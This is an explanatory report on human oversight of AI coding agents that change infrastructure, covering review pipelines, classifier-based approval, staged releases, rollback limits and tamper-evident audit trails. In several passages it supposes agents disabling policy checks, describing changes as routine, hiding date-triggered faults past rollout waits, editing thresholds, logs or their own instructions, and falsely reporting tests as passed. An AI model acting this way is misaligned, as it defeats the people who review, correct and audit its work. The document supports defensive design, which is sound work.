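The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes a middle position. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes about 90% of the agent's code. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. To measure the time people spend, the team tracks human approvals, human comments and how long each pull request waits for a person.

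A typical change goes through these layers:

1. **Checks before the pull request.** Claude runs the tests and builds the software. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's work in progress, reads the change.
2. **Required tests.** Automated tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. **AI code review.** Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the system ranks the confirmed ones by severity.
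4. **Security review.** A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. **Human approval.** A classifier, which is a model that sorts changes into categories, decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two people. Some files always need a person.
6. **Merge queue.** The tests run again with the change applied to the newest version of the code.
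7. **Staged release.** Anthropic's employees use the new version first. It then goes to users who receive the latest releases, and later to those on the stable version.
8. **Recovery.** The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can switch a feature off, fix it or roll back the release.

The developer who blogs as paddo reports in *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026) that a person must always review changes to certain files, including those for billing, the automatic updater and the required tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The choice of files fits the shop's four questions well. The updater has a large blast radius because it can put new code on every user's computer, and the test files are part of the controls.

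In a July interview, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that code owners still manually reviewed every change to the product's core, while Claude fully reviewed many changes to its outer layers (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). The team had started with human review of everything and spent more than six months reducing it. It stopped requiring human review of certain files once it judged that AI review was catching every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds that change to a set of tests for the AI reviewer. According to paddo, the team keeps a revision to the reviewer only if it improves the test score.

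The process also had early problems. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that the change hadn't touched.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, although better models may explain part of it. The number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20%.

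The team's target would be riskier for the shop, because reverts and incidents reveal only the failures that somebody notices. The engineer who launched an agent may also be the only person who looks at its work. Wu said that in most product areas execution now matters somewhat less than judgment about what to build, but that infrastructure still demands close attention to every detail.

Engineers also learn a system partly by reviewing ordinary changes, so if they review fewer of them, they may understand the system less well over time. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase.

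### What reviewers say helps

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, about how they were coping. They then surveyed 2,590 other developers there in July and August 2026.

Most respondents said their reviews had shifted from details toward larger concerns such as design and intent (71% agreed and 14% disagreed). Most also said they spent more effort checking whether a change solved the right problem (56% agreed and 15% disagreed). At the shop, a reviewer would ask why the order page needs customers' addresses, which is a better use of a person's time than checking punctuation.

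But reviewers didn't always choose the move. Interviewees said AI made it possible by removing small errors, but also that the number and size of changes forced them to read less closely. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% of survey respondents said they more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. This is a problem for infrastructure, where a small detail such as `-/+` can be the most important part of a change.

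In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had improved their speed. But people who used AI for review or saw more of its comments were no better at keeping up with the volume, and those who used it reported slightly more difficulty. This is most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, so the result doesn't show that AI review makes the load worse, but it does suggest that a company can't solve the problem just by adding an AI reviewer.

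The survey asked people to pick the two most helpful practices, apart from AI review techniques, among those they had used or seen:

| Practice | Share who put it in their top two |
|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context about the author's intent | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 16% |
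| Authors finish a change before requesting review | 15% |
| Better tools for deciding which changes to review first | 8% |

Both favourites put more work on the author. When the author is an agent, that work should fall on the engineer who launched it. The engineer could read the plan first and write a sentence explaining the purpose of the change, such as "the order page needs to read the order tables and nothing else". A reviewer could then see at once that replacing the database wasn't part of the request.

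Only 17% of respondents had used sorting tools or seen anyone use them, and many people already sorted by hand, so the tools' low score doesn't show that sorting is unhelpful. In a separate question about managing their attention, 36% said they judged a change's risk before deciding how closely to read it. All these figures are opinions about what helps, and Newman and colleagues didn't test whether the practices catch more faults.

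### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. A second reviewer adds less if it misses the same faults as the first.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30% of faults. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

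If two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and their errors are independent, the second misses 30% of what the first missed, so 9% of faults get through (0.30 × 0.30). If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 18% get through. If they have exactly the same blind spots, 30% get through and the second review adds nothing. A company can't tell these cases apart by measuring each reviewer separately, because each catches 70% of faults in all three.

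Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to 30% than to 9%. paddo replayed real code changes with several models and found that a model tended to fail the same way on every run. One Claude model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while a Google model passed them every time. The experiment covered writing code, not reviewing it, but a model seems less likely to notice a mistake it would have made itself.

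paddo also looked at 51 occasions when another company's model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. The second model found a serious bug on 29 of them. One large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and paddo calls the numbers "a signal, not a benchmark". They also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Models from different companies can share blind spots too, since every model that paddo tried failed on one of the replayed changes.

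Osmani describes a larger comparison, in which an engineer ran four commercial AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that companies should use reviewers that are built differently from one another. This is sensible, but the figure also suggests that each tool missed most of what the others flagged, that many of the flags were false alarms, or both. If four independent reviewers each caught 70% of faults, only about 8% of the faults they found would be caught by just one reviewer.

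Some AI reviewers produce a lot of noise. Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests by coding agents in public projects. Maintainers merged 45% of those that only AI tools had commented on and 68% of those that only people had commented on. Among those with only AI comments that maintainers closed without merging, 60% had comments mostly about minor matters, judging by a keyword search. The lower merge rate doesn't prove that the AI comments did harm, because projects may leave a pull request to AI tools when nobody cares about it. The tools are also older than those companies use now.

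Agents can also copy bad habits from existing work. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed said that AI models reproduce patterns they find in the code. Suppose one of the shop's agents switches off a failing policy check to get a change merged, and the change is approved. Other agents that read the repository's history might do the same, and an AI reviewer that reads it might treat the practice as normal. The shop could limit this by enforcing its most important rules with fixed programs, which don't learn from examples.

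### When an AI does the sorting

An AI that decides which changes people see also decides, in effect, what happens to the changes they don't see. If the classifier marks the database replacement as low-risk, nobody at the shop can refuse it. The shop's managers would have chosen the classifier, but they wouldn't have decided whether to replace the database.

AI tools took on more of the work of approving changes during 2026. In March, Anthropic wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its AI reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". On 23 November, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Claude approve them under rules a company writes. GitHub had given its Copilot assistant a similar ability in September, according to KIberblick's *Claude Ship* (2026).

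Supporters of automated sorting can fairly ask whether people would sort changes any better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, an automated check caught more dangerous commands than people who approved each command by hand. The comparison covered only single commands, and Anthropic sells the product. Still, an automated check doesn't have to be very good to do better than a tired person at the end of a long queue.

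Even a good classifier leaves a lot of risk in the changes nobody reads. As an example of what Meta's risk model aims for, Adams and colleagues describe flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of the changes that cause incidents. A flagged change would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful changes would still be among the 90% that the model didn't flag.

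Those misses may also be more common than chance would predict when the same model writes and sorts the changes. The shop's agent added encryption because it took the edit for a harmless security improvement. A sorter running on the same model would probably make the same mistake and let the change through without a person reading it. An adversarial agent could also describe its change in a way that makes it sound routine.

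*Claude Approvals* (Mawer, 2026) suggests that classifiers should be able to add reviewers but never remove them. At the shop, fixed rules based on the four questions would set the minimum number of reviewers. The classifier could send a person a change that the rules had missed, such as a suspicious tag edit, but it couldn't excuse a permission change from review. If the classifier failed completely, the shop would still have its fixed rules. The Claude Code team's process gives its classifier more power, because the classifier can waive human approval for changes outside the protected files.

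Anthropic's new tool allows both arrangements. According to its documentation page, *Claude Approvals*, a company can set the required approvals by file path, by facts such as the number of changed lines, or by a classifier's output. When several rules apply, the strictest one wins, so a fixed rule that requires two people to approve changes to database files holds regardless of the classifier's output. If the company writes only rules that depend on the classifier, its output determines which approvals a change needs.

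The documentation also lists ways a change can merge when no one but its author has looked at it. The company may have forgotten to make the check mandatory in GitHub. If the policy requires one reviewer, the author can be that reviewer, and if it requires none, a change submitted by an agent can merge without a person seeing it. GitHub may also count Claude's approval as the one required by its own settings. All of these can happen without a misaligned AI. An administrator could set up the tool and wrongly believe that a person reviews every database change.

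The sorting rules are part of the review gate and need the same protection as the rest of it. Mawer criticises the tool's permissive starter policy because it doesn't protect the files that instruct a company's agents. An agent that can edit its own standing instructions without review could change how it handles every later task. One software team describes a better arrangement in *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*. It classes its sorting script as high-risk, so a person must approve any change to what counts as high-risk.

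A classifier that can only add human reviews can still weaken human authority by adding too many. If it flagged half of the shop's 120 weekly changes, reviewers would have about 60 hours of reading, and the database replacement would be one entry in a long queue of tag edits. An adversarial model could do this deliberately to get a change past reviewers. The shop should limit how many extra changes the classifier can send to people each week, and keep them in a separate queue from the changes the fixed rules select.

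## Releasing a change in stages and undoing it

When a harmful change gets past the rules and reviewers, a staged rollout gives the organization another chance to catch it while it affects only a few systems. Staging and rollback work well against faults that appear quickly and do no lasting damage.

### How a staged rollout works

Suppose the agent shortens how long the shop's web servers wait for the order database to respond. The new limit is too short, so a fifth of page requests fail.

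The pipeline first applies the new setting to one of the twenty servers. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* calls this a "one-box" stage, where the box is a single server or container. A company can also start with a group of users. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, releases its software first to its employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those who don't pay, according to its *Code Orange* (2025).

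The pipeline then compares the first server with the other nineteen. The faulty server handles 5% of requests and fails a fifth of them, so the shop's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Google uses the same figures to show that a company watching only the total could mistake the fault for normal variation. Comparing the server with its performance the day before is also risky, because customers behave differently from day to day. Google recommends tracking at most a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reflect problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow pages. Processor load is a poor choice for a service like the shop's because it often changes harmlessly, and engineers start to ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms.

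The pipeline also has to wait long enough for customers to use the changed system. A typical pipeline at AWS waits at least one hour after the first box, 12 hours after the first regional group, and two to four hours after each later group, according to an Amazon description quoted by Graphite, a company that sells code-review software. Because an hour without customers reveals almost nothing, the pipeline can also wait for a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests to one function.

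If the new setting passes, the pipeline might extend it to four servers and then to all twenty. If it fails, the pipeline stops and restores the old setting without waiting for a person. At Cloudflare, each team must define in advance which measurements count as failure, how the rollout proceeds, and what happens if a step fails.

People exercise authority here by choosing the signals and limits before the release. An agent that could edit them could let its own change through, for example by raising the permitted error rate to 25%. The shop should therefore keep them with the other approval settings, where the agent can't edit them.

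Terraform doesn't stage changes on its own, because one apply carries out the whole plan. The shop would have to divide its servers into groups and apply the change to each group separately. Some resources can't be divided. The shop has one order database, so it can't replace 5% of it. Nowland's *Continuous Delivery for Foundational Platforms* discusses why the usual release practices break down for core infrastructure that holds data. The shop could rehearse a database change on a copy, but the first real attempt would still affect every order.

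### How likely a small first group is to reveal a fault

Suppose a company with 10,000 machines releases a change to 1% of them and watches those 100 machines for an hour. If a fault shows on 1 machine in 50 each hour, each machine has a 98% chance of showing nothing. The chance that at least one of them shows the fault is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

If the fault appears on only 1 machine in 10,000 each hour, the chance of seeing it falls to 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. The company would probably conclude that the change was safe and release it everywhere, and the fault would then appear about once an hour.

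More generally, if a fault shows on a machine with probability *p* in any hour, the chance of seeing it on *m* machines within *h* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*mh*). What matters is the number of machine-hours, so a company can wait longer or use a larger group:

| How often the fault shows | 100 machines, 1 hour | 100 machines, 24 hours | 1,000 machines, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine in 50 each hour | 87% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
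| 1 machine in 1,000 each hour | 10% | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 machine in 10,000 each hour | 1% | 21% | 91% |
| Only after 30 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The company would have to wait about twelve and a half days to have a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 fault on 100 machines. Small companies are worse off. The shop, with its single server, would have only a 2% chance of seeing even the 1-in-50 fault within an hour.

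These figures assume that machines fail independently and that monitoring identifies the first failure. But one crash among 100 machines may look like the crashes that happen every day, so engineers might need to see several before suspecting the change.

Using a larger group is a reasonable way to catch rare faults that do little harm, but not rare faults that corrupt orders, because the company would have to let some orders be corrupted to find the fault.

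A larger group or a slightly longer wait doesn't help with a delayed fault. For example, a program that slowly fills a disk may run well for a month. An adversarial agent could deliberately delay a fault by writing code that acts only after a certain date, or only once most servers run the new version, and it might learn the length of the waiting period from the pipeline's files. Monitoring would show a healthy first group because the group would be healthy at that point. But a reviewer could see the date in the code before the release, so prior review is more useful than staging against this kind of attack.

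### Many rollouts at once

The number of changes in progress equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes to release. If the shop adopted AWS's minimum waits, with five later groups at three hours each, a release would take 28 hours (1 + 12 + 15), or about 1.2 days. About seven changes would be in progress at any time at the old rate of 40 a week, and about twenty at the agents' rate of 120 a week.

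Google strongly advises evaluating only one first group at a time, because overlapping groups distort each other's measurements. Following this advice would leave the shop 1.4 hours for each of the 120 changes, even if the pipeline ran all night and at weekends. Large operators often let releases overlap instead. At AWS, a morning change may already be in a large, late group when an afternoon change enters its first group. At Cloudflare, one system started more than 50 deployments in seven days, many in parallel.

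If errors rise while twenty changes are in progress, engineers could withdraw half of them, see whether the errors stop, and keep halving the remaining candidates. This takes four or five rounds, with a wait in each to see whether the errors stop. The search may also fail if two changes cause the fault together, and twenty changes form 190 possible pairs, compared with 21 for seven changes.

Waiting less would reduce overlap, but AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists it as a common mistake. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google is adapting its operations to AI, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues nevertheless expect traditional waiting times to become bottlenecks. They propose automated checks that can judge a system's health faster. Better checks can recognise a fault from fewer failures, but only after the fault has occurred.

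Papapanagiotou and colleagues also describe what they call the Intervening Pull Request Problem. By the time engineers discover a fault, dozens of other changes may have followed it, and returning to the last good version would remove those too, including security fixes. One of their remedies is the feature flag, a setting that turns a specific software behaviour on or off, so engineers can disable the faulty behaviour and leave everything else in place.

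Their other remedy is for AI to write and release a targeted repair, which engineers call fixing forward. This may be faster and less disruptive than a full rollback, but it is worse for human authority because it creates a new version when people have the least time to read it, while a rollback returns the shop to a version that people have already accepted and run. If agents write repairs during outages, the shop should at least limit them to undoing or disabling things until a person can review anything more.

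### Three outages that began with unstaged changes

Incident reports on three outages at Google and Cloudflare show what can happen when part of a change reaches every machine at once. None of these outages involved a change made by AI, but they are relevant because agents will use the same kinds of release systems, and use them more often.

On 29 May 2025, Google released new code for Service Control, which checks whether requests to its cloud services are authorised and within their quotas. According to the company's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), the code went out region by region without trouble. It contained a fault that only a certain kind of policy entry could trigger, and no such entry existed yet. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields entered one of the system's databases. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds,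 and Service Control crashed in every region.

Google had released the new code in stages over the two weeks before the outage, but it hadn't done the same with the data that triggered the fault. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the code's off switch everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded a database they all depended on.

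Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to spread such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. It also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default. According to the report, a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a permissions change that engineers were releasing gradually across a group of databases. Every five minutes, a program queried these databases to build a file for recognising automated visitors, then sent the file to the whole network. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the new permissions made the query return duplicate entries. The enlarged file exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's traffic software, which then failed.

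The gradual update made the fault harder to diagnose. The query produced a good or bad file depending on which part of the database group answered it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers first suspected an attack. They began working to restore an older file at 13:37, about two hours after the first customer errors, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. They also had to stop the program from making new files, since the next one could have undone the repair.

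On 5 December, Cloudflare was rolling out a larger memory buffer in stages to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that applies changes to every server within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), turning it off exposed a fault that had been in the code for years. The resulting outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

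The engineers had turned off the tool with a kill switch, a control meant for quickly disabling misbehaving rules. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly endorses kill switches as a reliability feature. Cloudflare had used this one successfully before, but never on this type of rule. Using an emergency control also changes the system, so companies need to test it on every kind of change it may have to stop.

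After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to release its configuration changes in stages, but it hadn't finished this work when the December outage happened. It has since built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration gradually, watches for problems and rolls back automatically. Software that receives an unreadable file should now keep using the last good one. Cloudflare reports that these changes would have prevented both outages. Although this is the company's own judgment, it fits the causes well.

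Infrastructure code is largely configuration, so the shop should stage configuration changes as well as new software. It should also consider what other systems will do with a change. Cloudflare carefully staged a change to its database permissions, but the effects still spread everywhere.

As one remedy, Google and Cloudflare both decided that some checks should "fail open", meaning that requests get through when the check breaks. This makes sense for a quota check, because turning away every customer is worse than letting a few exceed their limits. But the shop's pipeline should refuse to apply a change if its approval check can't confirm that a person approved it.

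### What a rollback cannot restore

A rollback restores the description of a system but not necessarily the system's contents. Suppose the shop applies the agent's encryption change, which replaces the order database with an empty one. An engineer notices an hour later and restores the old configuration files. Because those files specify an unencrypted database, Terraform plans another replacement. Applying that plan would destroy the encrypted database, including every order from the past hour, and create a second empty one.

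Leaked secrets can't be recalled either. If an agent puts a database password in a public file, deleting the line leaves the password in the file's history and in any copies people have made. The organization has to replace the password and assume somebody used the old one.

Revoking a permission doesn't undo what the holder has already done with it. An agent with administrator rights for an hour could create another account, copy the customer table or delete logs. Some temporary credentials also keep working until they expire, even after the permission behind them is revoked.

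The times in this table are rough estimates for a company like the shop, assuming that it has prepared:

| Change | How to undo it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature behind a flag | Turn off the flag | Seconds | Anything customers did or saw while it was on |
| New version on the web servers | Restore the old version or send traffic to the old servers | Minutes | Data that the new version wrote |
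| Network rule open to the internet | Restore the old rule | Minutes | Copies of data that outsiders took |
| Extra permission | Revoke it and end active sessions | Minutes to hours | Everything the holder read, changed or created |
| Published password or key | Replace it wherever the shop uses it | Hours | Whatever someone did with the old one |
| Deleted database with a backup | Restore the backup | Hours to a day | Loss of orders since the last backup |
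| Deleted database without a backup | No reliable way | – | Loss of all the orders |

Preparation makes a large difference to the faster rows. AWS's *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies* warns against modifying running systems in place, because engineers then have to modify them again to recover. The shop could start twenty new servers, move customers to them, and keep the old ones running for a day. To undo the release, it would only have to send customers back. Keeping the old servers doubles the number the shop pays for that day.

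A rollback can also fail because the agent reverses it. For example, an agent assigned to make the order page faster may resubmit its change after someone rolls it back, because the page is slow again. Engineers therefore need a way to stop the agents as well as the release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe emergency controls at Google that let staff pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, and withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval.

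### Protecting data that a rollback cannot bring back

Cloud providers offer deletion protection, a setting that makes them refuse to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It is easy to turn on and stops many accidents, including those where nobody noticed that a plan would replace the database. But an agent that may modify the database can often turn off the protection and then delete it. The shop should give the permission to turn it off only to the identity that needs two people's approval. Terraform has a similar setting, but it is a line in the configuration files, so an agent can remove it in the same edit that deletes the database.

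Backups need to be somewhere the agent can't reach. In the DataTalks.Club incident, the automated snapshots disappeared along with the database. The shop could copy its backups every night to a separate cloud account that the ordinary pipeline has no credentials for, and prevent anyone from deleting the copies for 90 days. The encryption key needs the same protection, since an agent could make every backup unreadable by destroying the key.

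The backup schedule determines how much data the shop can lose. With nightly backups, a deletion just before midnight would lose nearly a full day of orders. How long the shop keeps backups matters too. If a faulty change corrupts addresses and goes unnoticed for four months, every backup from the last 90 days will contain some of the damage.

Only a recent successful restore shows that a backup works. In a restore drill, an engineer would rebuild the database from the protected copy on a separate network, compare the number of orders with a recent count, open several orders, and record how long the drill took. Someone other than the usual expert should sometimes run the drill, without an agent's help. Otherwise the shop may discover during an outage that none of its staff can restore the database without the agent.

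Drills should also test whether staff can reach the systems and tools they need for a repair. In both of its outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and some internal tools depended on the network that had failed. The company has since built backup access for 18 important services, and it held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. During Google's outage, the page for informing customers and the monitoring that some customers ran on Google's cloud were also down. The shop's emergency access and alerts should therefore not depend on the systems they are meant to help repair.

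### Whether cheap reversal can replace prior review

Having people read changes before release might seem wasteful if the shop can undo any change within minutes. The Claude Code team already relies partly on rollback to reduce human review. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by CloudKitchens engineers Dauginis and Chen, argues that companies will need solid, lightweight ways to keep bad code from customers as AI writes more code, and recommends staged releases as one of them. CloudKitchens uses staged releases for over 80% of its service updates.

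The argument is right for some changes. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 page requests a minute and releases the faulty time limit to one server, which receives 50 requests a minute and fails 10 of them. If the pipeline stops the release after ten minutes, about 100 page loads have failed, and most of those customers will have reloaded the page. Half an hour of an engineer's time could easily cost the shop more than those failures, and the engineer might have missed the fault.

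The example works because the fault was obvious, the harm was small and restoring the old setting repaired everything. Changes that expose data, grant permissions, destroy records or weaken controls don't meet these conditions, but they already go to a person under the sorting questions. Easy reversal is therefore a good reason to let a program handle the other changes.

The operators' evidence doesn't support going much further. Dauginis and Chen haven't yet seen AI-written code lower quality, but they credit "careful human inspection" for this, so their company has combined staging with review. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimated that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. That is a large benefit for an automated safeguard, but it leaves three-quarters of incidents to other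 methods. The estimate also predates the current volume of AI-written changes.

A staged rollout tests whether the system still works, but people may object to a change that works. If an agent lets a shop's order page read customers' addresses, no page fails, so the pipeline extends the permission to every server. The shop can revoke the permission in a minute, but only after someone learns about it and decides to remove it.

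A change also becomes harder to undo over time. At 120 changes a week, another agent may soon build a delivery feature that needs those addresses, and a third may build a report on top of that. Someone who objects a month later would have to dismantle all three. The shop can keep the choice open longer by giving such permissions an expiry date, so they lapse unless a person renews them.

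## Keeping a record that shows who decided what

Someone who objects to a change a month after its release first has to find out who asked for it and who approved it. By then the engineers may have forgotten the details and the agent's session will have ended, so the organization must rely on its records from the time.

Ordinary logs often don't show who decided what. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that a log may show that a payment went through without showing who wanted or approved it. They propose linking what a person wanted, how the task passed from one agent to another, what each agent had permission to do, and what happened.

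### What the record must contain

For an infrastructure change, the shop would need eight kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer's exact words | The tool that starts the agent |
| Agent | Its own identity, model version and standing instructions | The tool that starts the agent |
| Launcher | The person who started the agent | The company's sign-in system |
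| Plan | The saved plan and its fingerprint | The pipeline |
| Approval | The approver, the time and the fingerprint of the approved plan | The Git hosting service |
| Credentials | The identity used, its permissions and its expiry time | The cloud provider |
| Cloud events | Every call that changed something or tried to | The cloud provider |
| Reversal | Who undid the change, when, and which change it was | The pipeline |

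Recording the model version lets the shop check that model's other changes for the same mistake. The version alone isn't enough, because two agents running on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, as the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) notes. If the sorting rules let a change merge without a human approver, the approval record should name the rule and the people who approved the rule.

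The records also need a shared identifier, because matching them by time is unreliable when several releases overlap. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each request carry a trace identifier from one system to the next, along with the identity of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for.

### Tracing an open database port

Suppose a security researcher emails the shop to report that its order database answers connections from anywhere on the internet. The shop hadn't yet written a rule against this. An engineer works backwards:

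1. **Cloud event.** The provider's log shows that a network rule admitted `0.0.0.0/0` to port 5432 at 14:32. The call used the pipeline's apply identity, in a session named `run-4127`.
2. **Pipeline run.** Run 4127 applied a plan with the fingerprint `9c1e`, which came from pull request 883.
3. **Plan.** The saved plan contains the address range `0.0.0.0/0`, so the reviewer could have seen it.
4. **Approval.** The agent opened the pull request at 14:17. David approved plan `9c1e` at 14:20, without a comment.
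5. **Request.** Elena had launched the agent and asked it to "let the new web servers reach the order database".

The engineer knows that Elena asked for something narrow, the agent chose far too wide a range, and David approved it. Three minutes might have been enough to read such a short plan, so the times don't prove that David approved it without reading it, but somebody can now ask him. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals should provide.

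The engineer closes the port at 16:05 and links the reversal to run 4127. The two times show that the database was open for 93 minutes, so the shop knows which connections to investigate.

Now suppose the agent had run a command with Elena's credentials instead:

| Field in the cloud log | Through the pipeline | With Elena's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `pipeline-apply` | `elena` |
| Session | `run-4127` | A session on Elena's laptop |
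| Next record | The run, then the plan and the approval | None |

The chain breaks at the first step. There is no plan or approval, and the log entry would look the same if Elena had typed the command herself. The agent's session history might show who ran the command, but it is on Elena's laptop, where an agent with her access could have changed it.

This arrangement is common, according to the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains standards for signing in to online services. Its members report that private equity firms have given AI assistants access to email and document systems using partners' credentials, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The foundation doesn't name the firms or say how many there are. In each case, the log records the agent's work under the name of a person who may not have known about it.

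Delegation between agents can obscure who requested an action, even when every agent has its own credentials. If Elena's agent passes the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third, the cloud provider may record only the third. To prevent this, each agent would have to record whom it was acting for and pass that information on.

### Protecting the record

An agent that can edit the audit trail can remove its own mistakes from it, so the shop should keep the trail in a separate cloud account that its agents can't enter. Kühlewind and Birkholz also separate the record store from the agent, because an agent's records about itself can help engineers find faults but can't prove to an outsider what it did. They allow each agent's operator to run its own store instead and exchange records with the others, but this requires more trust in the operators.

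The record should be kept in an append-only store, where the pipeline and other systems can add entries but can't change or delete them. Many storage services can enforce this for a fixed period, even against administrators.

Chained hashes make it possible to detect tampering if this protection fails. A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a text. In a chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's text and the hash before it:

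hash of entry *n* = H(text of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opened pull request 883 | `0000` | `a41f` |
| 2 | David approved plan 9c1e | `a41f` | `7c02` |
| 3 | Run 4127 applied plan 9c1e | `7c02` | `e95b` |

Suppose an intruder changes "David" to "Elena" in the second entry. When a program recomputes that entry's hash, it gets `19d8` instead of `7c02`, so the change is obvious. The intruder could replace the stored hash with `19d8`, but the third entry would still contain `7c02`. If the intruder updated the third entry to match, that entry's hash would change from `e95b`.

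At that point the chain would be consistent again, and only somebody who had kept a copy of `e95b` could tell that it was false. The shop therefore has to send the latest hash somewhere else regularly, for example to its auditor every hour. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last copy. Real hashes are much longer, because four characters allow only 65,536 possibilities, and an intruder could try different wordings until one produced the right hash.

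None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If a faulty pipeline records David as the approver when nobody approved the plan, or an agent writes "all tests passed" without running them, the chain will preserve the false entry. The best protection is to take each fact from the system where the event happened, so the approval comes from the Git hosting service and the network change from the cloud provider. An agent would then have to make several systems produce false records that agree with each other.

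A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. The cloud provider's log shows who opened the port, but not who then connected to the database or which orders they read. The shop would need network and database logs for that, and companies often leave these off because they are large and expensive. Comparing two logs can expose some gaps. If the provider's log shows a network change with no matching pipeline run, either someone bypassed the pipeline or the pipeline failed to record the run.

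### When agents work under developers' names

Some companies make rules that apply only to agents' changes. Suppose the shop makes every agent change wait a day before it merges. If Elena's agent submits its work through her account, the change can merge at once. In public infrastructure projects, agent work under developers' names outnumbers disclosed agent work by 2.6 to 1, according to *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, so a rule like this could miss most agent changes.

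The researchers found this work by searching each edit for 14 kinds of trace, such as an agent's email address, a line naming an agent as co-author, or the footer "Generated with Claude Code". The study calls a pull request "human" if the researchers found none of these traces, though developers can remove them.

Mistakes about authorship can also reverse a statistical result. About a third of the pull requests that looked human at first came from automation bots, conventional programs that mostly update software packages. Maintainers merged 79% of human pull requests, 52% of the bots' and 87% of undisclosed agents'. Counting all three groups as human would give a merge rate of about 71%. Disclosed agents, at 76%, would then appear to do better than people, although people's actual rate was higher.

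Comparisons between agents have a similar problem. Maintainers merged 87% of pull requests when a developer submitted GitHub Copilot's work, but only 70% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. The two rates were nearly equal for Claude. A company that ranked agents by merge rate might therefore be measuring how developers submit the work.

The shop can avoid part of the problem by basing its rules on what a change does, as the four sorting questions do. It still has to know who launched an agent, because that person shouldn't provide the independent approval. The pipeline could refuse any change from an agent's account that doesn't name that person. No system can detect an engineer who copies an agent's text into a file by hand, but the shop can still hold people responsible for whatever they submit under their own names.

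### Standards for identity and signed records

The OpenID Foundation's most important recommendation is that agents have their own identities instead of borrowed ones. An agent's credentials should be verifiably linked to both its software and the person or organisation it works for, and every log entry should include that link. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers, bound to whoever operates them.

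Kühlewind and Birkholz would build the audit trail mostly from existing standards and drafts. At the shop, these could have the following uses:

| Standard or draft | Possible use at the shop |
|---|---|
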